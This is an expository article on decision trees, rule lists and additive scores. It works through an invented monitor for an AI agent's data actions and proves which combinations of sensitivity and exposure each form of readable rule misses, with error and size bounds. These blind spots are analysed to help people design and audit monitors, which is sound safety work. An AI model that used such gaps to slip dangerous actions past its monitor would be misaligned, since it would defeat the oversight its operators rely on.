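# Single-feature decision splits: what they can represent, and what rule-based AI monitors built from them miss

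## Features, splits, rules and monitors

A decision tree classifies a case by a sequence of simple tests, where the result of each test determines the next. In most trees, each test looks at a single property of the case, such as whether a loan applicant already owes the bank money. People can follow a tree by hand, which is a large part of why trees are still used for decisions that somebody may later have to justify. Engineers have built some monitors of AI systems in the same way, so that people can read them. These monitors might miss an action that is dangerous because of a combination of properties, none of which looks alarming alone. Whether tests on single properties can catch such a combination depends on how the monitor combines the tests.

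### Features and tests

A feature is one measured or computed property of a case. Statisticians usually call it a "variable", and older machine learning research uses the term "attribute". *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes Saturday mornings by four features: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature, humidity, and whether it is windy. Features can also be numbers, such as a bank balance or a score between 0 and 1.

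If two mornings have the same values for all four features but belong to different classes, no rule over those features can tell them apart, whatever form its tests take. Quinlan calls such features inadequate for the task. A monitor can miss a danger because nobody measured the relevant property, a problem that better rules cannot fix, or because its rules cannot combine the measured properties.

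A single-feature test compares one feature with a fixed value. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, write it as xi > k, where xi is the feature and k is a constant. For a feature with named values, such as the outlook, the test checks whether the value belongs to a chosen set. On a graph with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the test x1 > 0.75 draws a vertical line and x2 > 0.75 draws a horizontal one, which is why researchers also call these tests "axis-parallel" or "axis-aligned". They also call a test a split, because it divides the cases into groups.

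An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several features with a fixed value:

a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + ad·xd > k

Here the a's are the weights and d is the number of features. The test's boundary is a straight line at any angle when there are two features, and a plane when there are three. A single-feature test is an oblique test with every weight but one set to zero, so oblique tests are more general. Some researchers had called such trees "multivariate", but Murthy and colleagues preferred "oblique" because "multivariate" also covers curved boundaries, and their tests are all straight.

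An oblique boundary is a straight line or plane that separates two classes and is not parallel to any feature axis. One oblique test can reproduce it exactly, but a tree of single-feature tests has to approximate it with a staircase.

### Trees, leaves and paths

A tree starts at a root, which holds the test that every case meets first. Each result leads either to a further test or to a leaf, and a leaf gives a label. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis, illustrates this with a small tree, trained on simulated data, for deciding whether a bank should grant credit:

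- Does the applicant already have a personal loan with the bank? If yes, refuse.
- If no, is the balance below 10,354.5? If yes, refuse.
- If no, is the applicant older than 26.5? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

The tree has three splits and four leaves. A binary tree, in which every test has two results, always has one fewer split than leaves, because each new split replaces one leaf with two. A tree's size is its number of leaves, and Murthy and colleagues use the same measure when they call one tree smaller than another. A tree's depth is the number of tests on the longest path from root to leaf, which is three for this tree.

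A tree's size can be much greater than its depth. The credit tree is a chain in which each test has one exit, so its depth grows almost as fast as its size. In a balanced tree, each further level doubles the number of leaves. A balanced tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, but any one case passes through only ten tests. The explanation of a single decision can therefore be short even when the whole tree is far too large for anyone to take in.

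To reach "approve", an applicant must have no loan, have a balance of at least 10,354.5, and be older than 26.5. A condition whose parts must all hold is called a conjunction. Every path from root to leaf is a conjunction of the results of the splits along it. Three paths end in "refuse", so the full condition for refusal is an "or" of three conjunctions.

The same thing has a geometric reading. Each single-feature test on a path narrows the permitted interval of one feature, and what remains at the leaf is a box: the set of cases in which every feature lies within its own fixed interval. (The interval may run on without limit on one side, as "older than 26.5" does, or cover every value if the path never tests that feature.) Marton writes the whole tree as a sum over its leaves, which for L leaves comes to

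t(x) = λ1·[x in R1] + λ2·[x in R2] + … + λL·[x in RL]

where R1 is the box that belongs to leaf 1, λ1 is the output at that leaf, and the square bracket equals 1 if the case x lies in the box and 0 if it does not. For a monitor the outputs might be 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. The boxes do not overlap and together they cover every possible case, so exactly one bracket equals 1, and the output of that leaf is the output of the tree.

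A tree of single-feature tests combines features along its paths. Each test looks at one feature, but a decision can depend on several. A rule is an if-then statement that leads from a condition to a label, and a single-feature rule is one whose condition mentions only one feature. The credit tree contains a single-feature rule for refusal, "If the applicant has a loan, refuse," but none for approval. For example, being 40 years old is not enough by itself to get a loan.

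Quinlan's table lists 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unspecified activity and five not. The tree that his program builds from the table tests the outlook first. It labels overcast mornings suitable without a further test, and uses humidity to classify sunny mornings and wind to classify rainy ones. It labels all 14 mornings correctly, whereas a classifier that uses only one of the four features gets at most 10 right, however it assigns labels to that feature's values. Wind looks especially useless alone, since three of the six windy mornings are suitable and three are not. But among the rainy mornings, it separates the suitable from the unsuitable without error.

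This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature on the label depends on the value of another. A tree can represent an interaction because it can test the wind on one branch and not on another.

### Where tree learning came from

Statisticians and computer scientists came to tree learning by different routes. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) dates the start to 1963, when Morgan and Sonquist published Automatic Interaction Detection, a program that built trees to predict a number. Statisticians showed little interest at first. CART (Classification And Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984, did much to revive the subject. It grows a large tree and then prunes it to the size with the lowest estimated error. Quinlan came from expert systems, programs that ran on rules an engineer had obtained by interviewing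 a human specialist. Interviews typically yielded a few rules per day of work, and a complex task might need hundreds or thousands, so he wanted a program to find them from examples. He developed ID3 from Hunt's Concept Learning System of 1966, in response to a chess problem from Donald Michie, which was to decide from features of the position whether the side with king and knight will lose to king and rook within a fixed number of half-moves. C4.5, Quinlan's extension of ID3, followed in 1993. ID3, CART and C4.5 all learn greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each step without looking ahead.

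Trees soon became known as interpretable. Murthy and colleagues attribute this to the tests, whose meaning is clear to anyone who knows the domain. A loan officer, for example, knows what a balance is. Marton stresses the path through the tree, which lets a person trace how the model reached a decision and question any step. Bau Lab's *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* counts trees among the models that researchers designed in the 1980s for people to understand, and credits trees to Breiman, although Loh's chronology begins two decades earlier. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gave trees an A+ for interpretability but thought they were good but not great predictors.

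The grade applies only to small trees. In *Simplifying Decision Trees*, Quinlan warned that trees built from examples are often too complex for experts to understand, even when they are accurate. Michie gave an example from chess, in which ID3 produced a tree for an endgame that was correct for every position but that chess experts could not understand at all.

One remedy, from Quinlan's *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987), was to extract individual if-then rules from a tree, use the training cases to generalise each rule and check its reliability, and then refine the collection as a whole. The resulting set was usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. A related form is the rule list, a series of if-then rules read in order, where the first rule that applies determines the outcome. The credit tree already has this form: refuse if there is a loan;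 otherwise refuse if the balance is low; otherwise approve if the applicant is over 26.5; otherwise refuse.

### Monitors

A monitor is a separate check that watches a system's inputs, outputs or internal signals and flags cases for action, such as blocking the case, holding it for human review, or just logging it. It can miss a dangerous case, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a safe one. A monitor could avoid every miss by flagging everything, or every false alarm by flagging nothing, so neither count means much without the other. A miss lets the harm through, while false alarms use up reviewers' time and can lead reviewers to stop paying attention if there are enough of them.

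Even if a monitor catches the right cases, being able to read its rules has mostly practical benefits for an operator, the person who runs the system day to day. An alarm that comes with its condition ("customer data, destination outside the company") indicates where to look. A bare danger score of 0.87 from a neural network gives the operator much less to start from. If the rule is too strict, the operator can move one threshold and work out beforehand which cases will be classified differently.

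An auditor, by contrast, has to judge whether the monitor covers the dangers its builders claim it covers, preferably before one of them occurs. Test cases help, but they only show how the monitor treats those cases. If the rules are written out, the auditor can search for a dangerous case that no rule would catch.

Readable rules can still be bad, and an attacker who obtains them can read them too. A clear condition on "sensitivity" also doesn't guarantee that the underlying number measures sensitivity well.

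Readable monitors can take forms other than trees and rule lists. An any-alarm monitor gives each feature a permitted range and raises an alarm as soon as any feature leaves its range. This is a set of single-feature rules in the strict sense, because each range check can trigger the alarm on its own. An additive score adds up terms that each depend on one feature and compares the total with a threshold. Middling values on several features can push the total over the threshold, even if no single term is decisive. Someone might describe any of these monitors as looking at features "one at a time", so that description doesn't establish whether a given monitor can respond to a combination of features.

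### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent works inside a company, where it reads files, sends messages and moves data. A monitor gives each action two scores from 0 to 1. The score x1 measures how sensitive the action's data is, from 0 for public material to 1 for the most closely held secrets. The score x2 measures how exposed the destination is, from 0 for a locked internal archive to 1 for the open internet. The example and all its numbers are made up.

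An action is dangerous when its sensitivity score x1 and exposure score x2 add up to more than 1.5. Posting a press release on the company's website might score 0.05 for sensitivity and 0.95 for exposure, so it is safe. Copying salary records into the archive, at 0.9 and 0.1, is also safe. Sending a customer list to an outside contractor, at 0.8 and 0.8, is dangerous, even though posting the press release scores higher for exposure and copying the salary records scores higher for sensitivity.

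The example assumes that actions are spread evenly over a square, with each score running from 0 to 1. Most of a real agent's actions would presumably score near 0 on both, but with an even spread, the share of actions in any region equals the region's area. The dangerous region is the triangle in the top right corner, with two sides of length 0.5, so 12.5% of actions are dangerous. Its long side, the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, is an oblique boundary, so the single oblique test "is x1 + x2 over 1.5?" identifies the dangerous actions exactly. The example also assumes that both scores are accurate, so any miss or false alarm comes from the form of the monitor's rules and the thresholds in them.

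## What each form of single-feature rule can express

Two monitors can use the same scores and thresholds but catch different actions if one raises an alarm when either score is high and the other only when both are. Most readable monitors take one of five forms: a single threshold, an any-alarm monitor, a rule list with one test per rule, an additive score, or a tree. A form can express a condition if some choice of tests, thresholds and labels gives the right answer in every possible case.

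The differences are easiest to see with yes/no features, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. Two such features allow four cases (00, 01, 10 and 11), three allow eight, and a condition only has to specify which cases are dangerous. Mathematicians call such a condition a Boolean function. Four of them are enough to tell most of the forms apart:

- "a and b": the data is confidential and the destination is outside the company.
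- "Exactly one of a and b", also known as XOR, for "exclusive or": the agent reports sending an email that the mail log doesn't show, or the log shows one that the agent didn't report.
- "At least two of three": the hour is unusual, the destination is new, the transfer is large, and any two of these together are dangerous.
- "(a and b) or (c and d)": confidential data leaves the company, or a code change goes live and nobody has reviewed it.

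### One threshold

A single test such as x1 > 0.5 divides cases into two groups at one value of one feature. Tests of this form can express exactly those conditions that depend on one feature and switch between safe and dangerous only once as that feature increases. With yes/no features, these conditions are "a", "not a", and the same for every other feature. All four test conditions depend on at least two features, so a single threshold can't express any of them.

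### The any-alarm monitor

If the permitted range runs from l1 to u1 for x1, from l2 to u2 for x2, and so on, an action passes an any-alarm monitor only if

l1 ≤ x1 ≤ u1 and l2 ≤ x2 ≤ u2 and … and ld ≤ xd ≤ ud

which describes a box. Conversely, any box gives an any-alarm monitor, with the sides of the box as the permitted ranges. Any-alarm monitors therefore express exactly the conditions whose safe cases form a single box. The credit tree is an any-alarm monitor in disguise. It refuses anyone who has a loan, a low balance, or an age of 26.5 or less, and the applicants it approves fill one box.

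To check whether an any-alarm monitor can express a condition, take the smallest box that contains every safe case. If that box also contains a dangerous case, the monitor can't express the condition, because any box that contains all the safe cases must contain the smallest one. For "a and b", the safe cases are 00, 01 and 10. The range of a must include 1 because 10 is safe, and the range of b must include 1 because 01 is safe, so the dangerous case 11 passes too. The other three conditions fail for the same reason. In each, every feature takes both values among the safe cases, so every range must allow both values and the monitor never raises an alarm.

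With yes/no features, an any-alarm monitor built from single-feature rules can express only an "or" of single values, such as "a or b". It can flag all confidential data or all outside destinations, but it can't flag only the combination of the two.

Engineers can fit this form of rule to records of safe operation alone, by taking the lowest and highest value of each feature as its range. If the true safe region is a box, the fitted box never extends beyond it and can only grow towards it as records accumulate. An oblique boundary offers no such guarantee. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) explain in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, no method can learn even a straight line in two dimensions from examples on one side of it. They also show that learning becomes possible with additional unlabelled cases from a source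 that covers the real ones well enough. Still, a team with years of normal logs and hardly any disasters has a reason to choose a box, whether or not the safe region is one.

### The rule list with one test per rule

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced decision lists, his name for rule lists. The last condition in such a list always holds, so every case gets a label. In the simplest lists, every other condition is a single test:

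- If the destination is the company's archive, no alarm.
- Otherwise, if the action involves customer data, alarm.
- Otherwise, if the action involves source code, alarm.
- Otherwise, no alarm.

Rivest used a list of this shape to show that one-test lists can express rules that a plain "and" or a plain "or" cannot. The archive rule is an exception to the two rules below it, and it works only because it comes first. An any-alarm monitor is the special case in which every rule but the last raises an alarm.

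Eiter, Ibaraki and Makino (1998), in *Decision Lists and Related Boolean Functions*, give an exact criterion for yes/no features. Unless every case has the same label, a condition has a one-test list if and only if

1. some single value of one feature settles the answer, whatever the other features are, and
2. the condition that remains when this feature has its other value also has a one-test list.

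The proof starts with a correct list. The value that triggers its first rule determines the answer, and the remaining rules form a one-test list for all other cases. Conversely, if a value determines the answer and a one-test list handles all other cases, a correct list can test for that value first and then apply the list for the other cases.

For "a and b", the value a = 0 settles the answer, because the action is then safe. Among the remaining cases, b = 0 settles it. The list is "if not a, no alarm; if not b, no alarm; otherwise, alarm". The other three conditions fail at the first step:

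- With XOR, the answer still depends on b whether a is 0 or 1.
- With "at least two of three", a = 1 leaves "b or c" and a = 0 leaves "b and c".
- With "(a and b) or (c and d)", a = 1 leaves "b or (c and d)" and a = 0 leaves "c and d".

The features in each condition are interchangeable, so what holds for feature a holds for the others. In a one-test list for any of these conditions, the first useful rule would give the wrong output for some inputs.

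The same criterion gives a procedure for fitting a one-test list to labelled data. The procedure finds a feature value that occurs only among cases with one label, makes it the next rule, deletes the cases it covers, and repeats. It never has to backtrack, because deleting cases can't make another usable value unusable. If no usable value is left while cases with both labels remain, no one-test list fits the data. Eiter and colleagues give a version whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the table.

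Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2018), in *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions*, found that one can also recognise one-test lists by counting. Their result concerns conditions in which an additional "yes" never turns a dangerous case into a safe one. Such a condition has two kinds of borderline case: dangerous cases that become safe if any one "yes" changes to "no", and safe cases that become dangerous if any one "no" changes to "yes". If n features matter, there are at least n + 1 borderline cases, and there are exactly n + 1 only if the condition has a one-test list. "a and b" has three (11, 01 and 10), as it should. "At least two of three" has six where a one-test list would have four, and "(a and b) or (c and d)" has six where a one-test list would have five. (XOR falls outside the result, since a second "yes" makes a dangerous case safe.)

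An auditor who knows that an additional warning sign never cancels a monitor's alarm could work out all of the monitor's answers from its answers on the borderline cases. With 20 relevant features there are over a million possible cases, but 21 tests are enough to confirm that such a monitor matches an intended one-test list.

### The additive score

An additive score raises an alarm when

f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fd(xd) > t

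Each term may be any function of its own feature, including a curve or a step, and t is the threshold. If every term is a multiple of its feature, the rule is an oblique test, so an additive score can express an oblique boundary exactly. A yes/no feature has only two values, so its term amounts to a single weight that is added when the feature is 1. The conditions that weighted sums of yes/no features can express are called threshold functions.

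An additive score can reproduce every one-test list by giving each rule more weight than all later rules together. For the archive list, the weights could be −4 for the archive, +2 for customer data and +1 for source code, and the monitor would raise an alarm if the total is above zero. An action that copies customer data and source code to the archive scores −1, so it passes, as it does under the list.

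The sum a + b > 1.5 expresses "a and b", and a + b + c > 1.5 expresses "at least two of three", which no one-test list could do. XOR remains out of reach. It would require all four of these inequalities:

f1(0) + f2(0) ≤ t

f1(1) + f2(1) ≤ t

f1(1) + f2(0) > t

f1(0) + f2(1) > t

Adding the inequalities for the two safe cases gives f1(0) + f1(1) + f2(0) + f2(1) ≤ 2t. Adding those for the two dangerous cases requires the same sum to exceed 2t, so no choice of functions and threshold can satisfy both. A term that depends on both features would remove the contradiction, but the score would no longer be additive.

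An additive score can't express "(a and b) or (c and d)" either, for the same reason. Cases 1100 and 0011 are dangerous, while 1010 and 0101 are safe. In each pair, every feature is 1 once and 0 once, so the two pairs have the same combined score. But the dangerous pair would have to score more than 2t and the safe pair at most 2t. In the example, 1100 is a leak of confidential data and 0011 is an unreviewed change to live code. The other two cases are harmless under this condition: 1010 is a reviewed change to live code that uses confidential data inside the company, and 0101 is an outside message without confidential data, together with an unreviewed code change that doesn't go live.

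Lozin and colleagues cite a theorem that a weighted sum of yes/no features can express a condition unless some group of dangerous cases and an equally large group of safe ones have the same total for every feature. A group may include the same case more than once.

Eiter and colleagues prove that a condition has a one-test list exactly when an additive score (a weighted sum) can express it and some formula made of "and", "or" and "not" mentions each feature at most once. The four test conditions cover every combination of these two properties. "a and b" has both, "at least two of three" has only the weighted sum, "(a and b) or (c and d)" has only the formula without repetition, and XOR has neither. An engineer therefore can't always replace an additive score with a readable one-test list, even if all features are yes/no.

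### Trees and sets of conjunctions

A set of conjunctions raises an alarm if at least one of its conjunctions holds. Any tree converts into such a set, with one conjunction for each alarm leaf. Any such set also converts into a tree, though the tree may have to repeat tests on several branches.

With yes/no features, each of these forms can express any condition. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) notes that a tree of depth k can express every condition on k features. The tree tests all k features on every path, so each of its 2^k leaves contains exactly one combination of values and can take that combination's label. For a XOR b, the tree tests a and then tests b on both branches, with the labels on one branch the reverse of those on the other. For "(a and b) or (c and d)", a tree that starts with a needs the tests of c and d in two places, once where a is 0 and once where a is 1 but b is 0. A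 tree of depth k can also use up to 2^k − 1 different features, because each branch can test different ones, so a tree of depth 3 can use seven.

With numerical features, the leaves of a single-feature tree are boxes, so its alarm region is a finite union of boxes. Such a tree can represent any finite union of boxes by testing every line of the grid formed by extending the boxes' sides. Each grid cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the union, so one label is correct for the whole cell. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) notes that oblique tests can produce leaves with slanted sides.

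A tree of single-feature splits cannot reproduce an oblique boundary exactly. Suppose one reproduced the line x1 + x2 = 1.5. The line has infinitely many points and the tree has finitely many leaves, so some leaf contains two points of the line, say (0.7, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.7). The leaf is a box, so it also contains (0.8, 0.8), which is dangerous because its sum is 1.6, and (0.7, 0.7), which is safe because its sum is 1.4. The leaf gives both the same label, so it mislabels one of them. The same argument works for any two points on the line, and for any oblique boundary in any number of dimensions, because such a boundary always involves at least two features.

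The proof assumes that scores can take any value in an interval. If scores have only two decimals, there are finitely many cases, so an exact tree exists, though it would probably be too large to read easily. A tree can also approximate the line as closely as desired, but a closer approximation needs more leaves.

Additive scores and trees can therefore each represent something the other cannot. An additive score can draw an oblique boundary exactly, and a tree can express XOR.

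### More than one test per rule

A rule list can express much more when each rule can have two tests. Rivest used k-DL to mean the conditions that a decision list can express with at most k tests per rule. Two tests per rule are enough to express all four test conditions. XOR, for example, becomes "if a and not b, alarm; if b and not a, alarm; otherwise, no alarm".

| Form | a and b | Exactly one of a and b | At least two of three | (a and b) or (c and d) |
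|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | no | no | no | no |
| Any-alarm monitor | no | no | no | no |
| Rule list, one test per rule | yes | no | no | no |
| Additive score | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rule list, two tests per rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree or set of conjunctions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rivest proved that lists with at most k tests per rule can express everything that trees of depth k can. Each path to an alarm leaf has at most k tests, so it can become one rule in a list that ends with "otherwise, no alarm". Some of these lists have no equivalent tree of depth k. For example, when k is 1, the tree tests only one feature, but the list can test a different feature in each rule.

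Rivest also claimed that for more than two features, and for k smaller than the number of features, lists with k tests per rule can express more conditions than these two older forms put together: an "or" of conjunctions with at most k tests each, and an "and" of "or" clauses with at most k tests each. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a mistake in his proof. Rivest had assumed that if four tests together guarantee an alarm, and no three of them do, then no set of shorter conjunctions can express the condition. They gave a counterexample with conjunctions of three tests. They also proved a stronger theorem, so Rivest's theorem still holds.

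Their example has n features. A case is dangerous when x1 is 1 and safe when x1 is 0, except that the label flips when all the other features are 1. A list with at most two tests per rule can express this for any n, because a later rule applies only where no earlier rule does. But the case in which x1 is 0 and all the others are 1 is dangerous, and changing any one feature makes it safe, so a single conjunction that covers this case and no safe one must test all n features. Each rule in the list is short, but a human reader can learn little from the last one without reading the rest.

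Rivest was mainly interested in learning such lists from examples. The procedure for one-test lists also works when the candidates are conjunctions of up to k tests, and for a fixed k there are few enough candidates to search. Ten yes/no features, for example, give 200 candidates with one or two tests. The search is larger, but the procedure still finds a list that fits the data whenever one exists.

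### Misses and false alarms in the invented example

In the company agent example, an action is dangerous when its sensitivity x1 and exposure x2 add up to more than 1.5, as they do for 12.5% of actions. A single threshold on sensitivity has to be at 0.5 or lower to catch every dangerous action, since an action with sensitivity just above 0.5 is dangerous if its exposure is close to 1. At 0.5, the monitor flags half of all actions, including 42.9% of the safe ones.

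An any-alarm monitor lets an action pass if x1 ≤ t1 and x2 ≤ t2. The riskiest action that passes has scores t1 and t2, so the monitor misses nothing as long as t1 + t2 is at most 1.5. It flags a share of 1 − t1·t2 of all actions, which is smallest when both thresholds are 0.75:

1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375

So even the best any-alarm monitor that misses no dangerous action flags 43.75% of all actions. Dangerous actions make up 12.5% of all actions, and the other 31.25% are false alarms. This means that the monitor flags 35.7% of the safe actions and that five of every seven alarms are false. The press release and the salary records both trigger alarms, although neither is close to dangerous.

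Raising the thresholds reduces false alarms but lets dangerous actions through, and every setting that catches any dangerous actions also raises false alarms. Any sensitivity threshold below 1 also flags very sensitive data that stays in the archive. The percentages assume that actions are spread evenly. If most actions scored low on both features, the monitor would flag far fewer, but it would still flag the press release and the salary records.

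The rule "both over 0.75" uses the same two thresholds with an "and" in place of the "or". It has no false alarms, because two scores over 0.75 always add up to more than 1.5. But it catches only half of the dangerous region, a square with an area of 0.0625. It catches the customer list at 0.8 and 0.8 but misses an action at 0.95 and 0.65, although each pair adds up to 1.6. No other pair of thresholds catches more without false alarms. With both thresholds at 0.5, the "and" rule misses nothing and flags 25% of all actions, including 14.3% of the safe ones. That false-alarm rate is well under half that of the best any-alarm monitor, which uses the same two scores and equally simple tests.

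A one-test list can express both of these "and" rules, and with numerical scores it can go further, because it can return to a feature with a new threshold:

- If x1 ≤ 2/3, no alarm.
- Otherwise, if x2 ≤ 2/3, no alarm.
- Otherwise, if x1 > 5/6, alarm.
- Otherwise, if x2 > 5/6, alarm.
- Otherwise, no alarm.

An alarm requires one score over 5/6 and the other over 2/3, so their sum exceeds 1.5 and there are no false alarms. The list catches two thirds of the dangerous actions, while the rule "both over 0.75" catches half.

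| Monitor | Share of all actions flagged | Share of dangerous actions missed | Share of safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 over 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Any-alarm, both thresholds at 0.75 | 43.75% | 0% | 35.7% |
| Both over 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Both over 0.75 | 6.25% | 50% | 0% |
| The five-rule list | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| x1 + x2 over 1.5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

Only the sum makes no errors, because the example defines danger as a sum, but longer one-test lists can approximate it arbitrarily closely. After two rules clear all actions with either score at or below 0.5, the undecided actions fill a square, and the boundary runs diagonally between two of its corners. Four more rules can cut a thin slice off each side, with "no alarm" for the two low ends and "alarm" for the two high ends. Each slice contains at most a tiny triangle of errors, and the boundary still joins two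 corners of the smaller square that remains, so the same cuts can be repeated. Using thinner slices reduces the total error.

This depends on having only two scores. Suppose a third score from 0 to 1 measured how hard an action is to undo, and an action were dangerous when the three scores totaled more than 1.5. A thin slice at the low end of any score would be about one-eighth dangerous, and a thin slice at the high end would be about one-eighth safe. Errors would accumulate from the first rule, and adding more rules couldn't remove them. A tree could still approximate this boundary as closely as desired, and an additive score could express it exactly.

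## How many splits and how much data an oblique boundary needs

Manwani and Sastry (2010) note in *Geometric Decision Tree* that a tree of single-feature splits grows large when it approximates an oblique boundary, but they don't calculate how large. If cases are evenly spread, the calculation requires little more than the area of a triangle.

### The staircase in two dimensions

Suppose a straight boundary rises or falls by m units of x2 for every unit of x1, where m is at most 1. (If the line is steeper, the two features can be swapped.) A leaf is a box, so the line crosses it in at most one piece. If that piece has width w, its height is m·w, so it is the diagonal of a w by m·w rectangle inside the leaf. The diagonal divides the rectangle into two triangles, one safe and one dangerous, each with area m·w²/2. The leaf has only one label, so it mislabels at least one of them.

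Suppose the line crosses L leaves, over stretches w1, w2, …, wL that add up to r. The total error is then at least

m·(w1² + w2² + … + wL²)/2 ≥ m·r²/(2L)

because a sum of squares with a fixed total is smallest when all the terms are equal.

In the company agent example, the boundary x1 + x2 = 1.5 has m = 1 and r = 0.5, so the bound is 1/(8L). A single oblique test makes no error here, but a tree that mislabels at most 1% of all actions needs at least 13 crossed leaves, and one that mislabels at most 0.1% needs at least 125. Halving the allowed error doubles the number of leaves needed.

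A staircase of equal columns attains the bound. It divides the range from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 into columns of equal width and cuts each column horizontally, halfway between the line's highest and lowest points in it. Only the upper leaf in each column raises an alarm. The line crosses each of the two leaves over half the column's width, so all the stretches are equal. With seven columns and a single leaf for all actions with x1 at or below 0.5, the tree has 15 leaves and mislabels about 0.9% of actions.

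A small change saves two more leaves. If the leaf on the left extends a little past 0.5, the line crosses it too, and no leaf goes to waste. With five leaves, this design is short enough to write out:

- If x1 ≤ 0.6, no alarm.
- If x1 is over 0.6 but not over 0.8, alarm if x2 > 0.8.
- If x1 > 0.8, alarm if x2 > 0.6.

This tree mislabels 2.5% of all actions, missing 12% of the dangerous ones and flagging 1.1% of the safe ones. The five-rule list in the previous section had no false alarms but missed a third of the dangerous actions. The same tree design mislabels 0.96% of actions with 13 leaves and exactly 0.1% with 125, so no smaller tree can reach either target.

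Some operators would accept false alarms but no misses. For them, the cut in each column must be at the line's lowest point in that column, and every column needs a second leaf, for safe actions, that the line doesn't cross. With 13 columns, the tree has 27 leaves and flags 1.1% of the safe actions, compared with 35.7% for the best any-alarm monitor that misses nothing. If the tree is balanced, each action passes through at most five tests. But an auditor who reads the whole tree finds 26 thresholds and has to notice that they all follow the line x1 + x2 = 1.5.

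The number of leaves needed also depends on the slope. The product m·r² is the area of the rectangle that has the boundary as its diagonal, and this rectangle is thin if the boundary is almost parallel to an axis. Suppose an action is dangerous when x2 + 0.02·x1 is over 0.9. This boundary is oblique, but the single test "is x2 over 0.89?" mislabels only 0.5% of cases. A tree needs 100 leaves to reach the same accuracy when the boundary is the diagonal of the whole square. A tree therefore becomes large when two or more features matter about equally over a wide range of cases, not whenever the boundary is oblique.

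### More than two features

With d features that all matter, the boundary is a flat piece of d − 1 dimensions. Suppose the leaves along it have sides of about w. Each leaf covers a patch of boundary of about w^(d−1), so covering the whole boundary takes about (1/w)^(d−1) leaves. Each of them mislabels a volume of about w^d. Multiplying the two gives a total error of about w, so the number of leaves grows as

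(1/error)^(d−1)

Long or flat boxes don't avoid this. If a box contains a patch of boundary with area a, the part of the box on each side of the patch has a volume of at least a constant times a^(d/(d−1)). Summing over L leaves, as in two dimensions, gives an error of at least a constant times L^(−1/(d−1)).

Halving the error therefore multiplies the number of leaves by about 2^(d−1), which is 4 for three features, 16 for five and 512 for ten. The depth grows much more slowly. With ten features, a balanced tree needs about nine more levels each time the error halves, so explaining a single decision takes about nine more tests.

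The formula describes how fast the tree grows, and the constants in front of it depend on d and on how the data are spread. If nearly all cases lie far from the boundary, a few leaves may bring the error below 1%. If many cases lie close to it, the tree needs more leaves. Features that rise and fall together reduce the number of leaves, because the cases then fill only a thin part of the space and the rest needs no splits. Features with zero weight don't count towards d, so d may be only three for a monitor with a hundred features.

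### Counting warning signs

A tree also needs many splits when a monitor has to count yes/no features, even though these features have no slanted lines. Suppose an action is dangerous when most of n warning signs are present, where n is odd. This means at least k = (n + 1)/2 signs. The condition "at least two of three" from the previous section is the case n = 3. An additive score handles any n by counting the signs present and comparing the total with n/2. The smallest tree that gets every case right has exactly 2·C(n, k) leaves, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k signs out of n.

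| Warning signs | Possible cases | Leaves in the smallest exact tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 924 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 705,432 |

No smaller tree works. A case with exactly k signs present is dangerous, so it ends in an alarm leaf. The path to that leaf must test all k of those signs. If it skipped one, the case without that sign would reach the same leaf, even though it has only k − 1 signs and is safe. Every case that reaches the leaf must therefore have those k signs, so no other case with exactly k signs can reach it. This means that each of the C(n, k) cases with exactly k signs needs its own alarm leaf. The same argument, with "present" and "absent" swapped, gives C(n, k) leaves without an alarm.

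We can build a tree of this size by testing the signs in a fixed order and stopping as soon as k are found present or k are found absent. At each alarm leaf, exactly k signs have been found present. If we count the untested signs as absent, each alarm leaf corresponds to a different case with exactly k signs present, so there are at most C(n, k) alarm leaves. By the same reasoning, there are at most C(n, k) other leaves.

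Several trees can represent the condition with far fewer leaves than one tree. With 21 signs, a vote among 21 trees that each test one sign gives the right answer with 42 leaves in total, because the vote counts the signs. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that slightly fewer trees are enough if each one is larger. With n signs and any fixed c, n − 2c trees can represent the condition, each with a size that grows no faster than n^(c+1). But a vote of one-test trees is an additive score with equal weights, so the saving comes from no longer using a single tree.

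### Trees that may err on a few cases

The table counts trees that make no mistakes. A monitor can usually tolerate some, so the exact count might overstate the cost.

A more forgiving bound can be derived from average sensitivity, which is the number of features that would each flip the answer if changed alone, averaged over all cases. O'Donnell and Servedio, in *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time*, prove that if a tree with L leaves computes a condition in which an additional "yes" never cancels an alarm, the condition's average sensitivity is at most the square root of log L. For "most of n signs", the average sensitivity grows as the square root of n, so the number of leaves must grow exponentially with n. Diakonikolas and Servedio (2018), in *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions*, note that no other weighted-sum condition on n features has a higher average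 sensitivity.

A related argument also covers trees that make mistakes. In an example with 21 signs, every combination is equally common, and a case's lead is the number of present signs minus the number of absent ones. A tree scores the lead if it raises an alarm and minus the lead if it doesn't. A tree that is always right averages 3.70 points per case. A tree that is wrong on 1% of cases averages at least 3.44, with the minimum occurring when its mistakes fall on the most lopsided cases.

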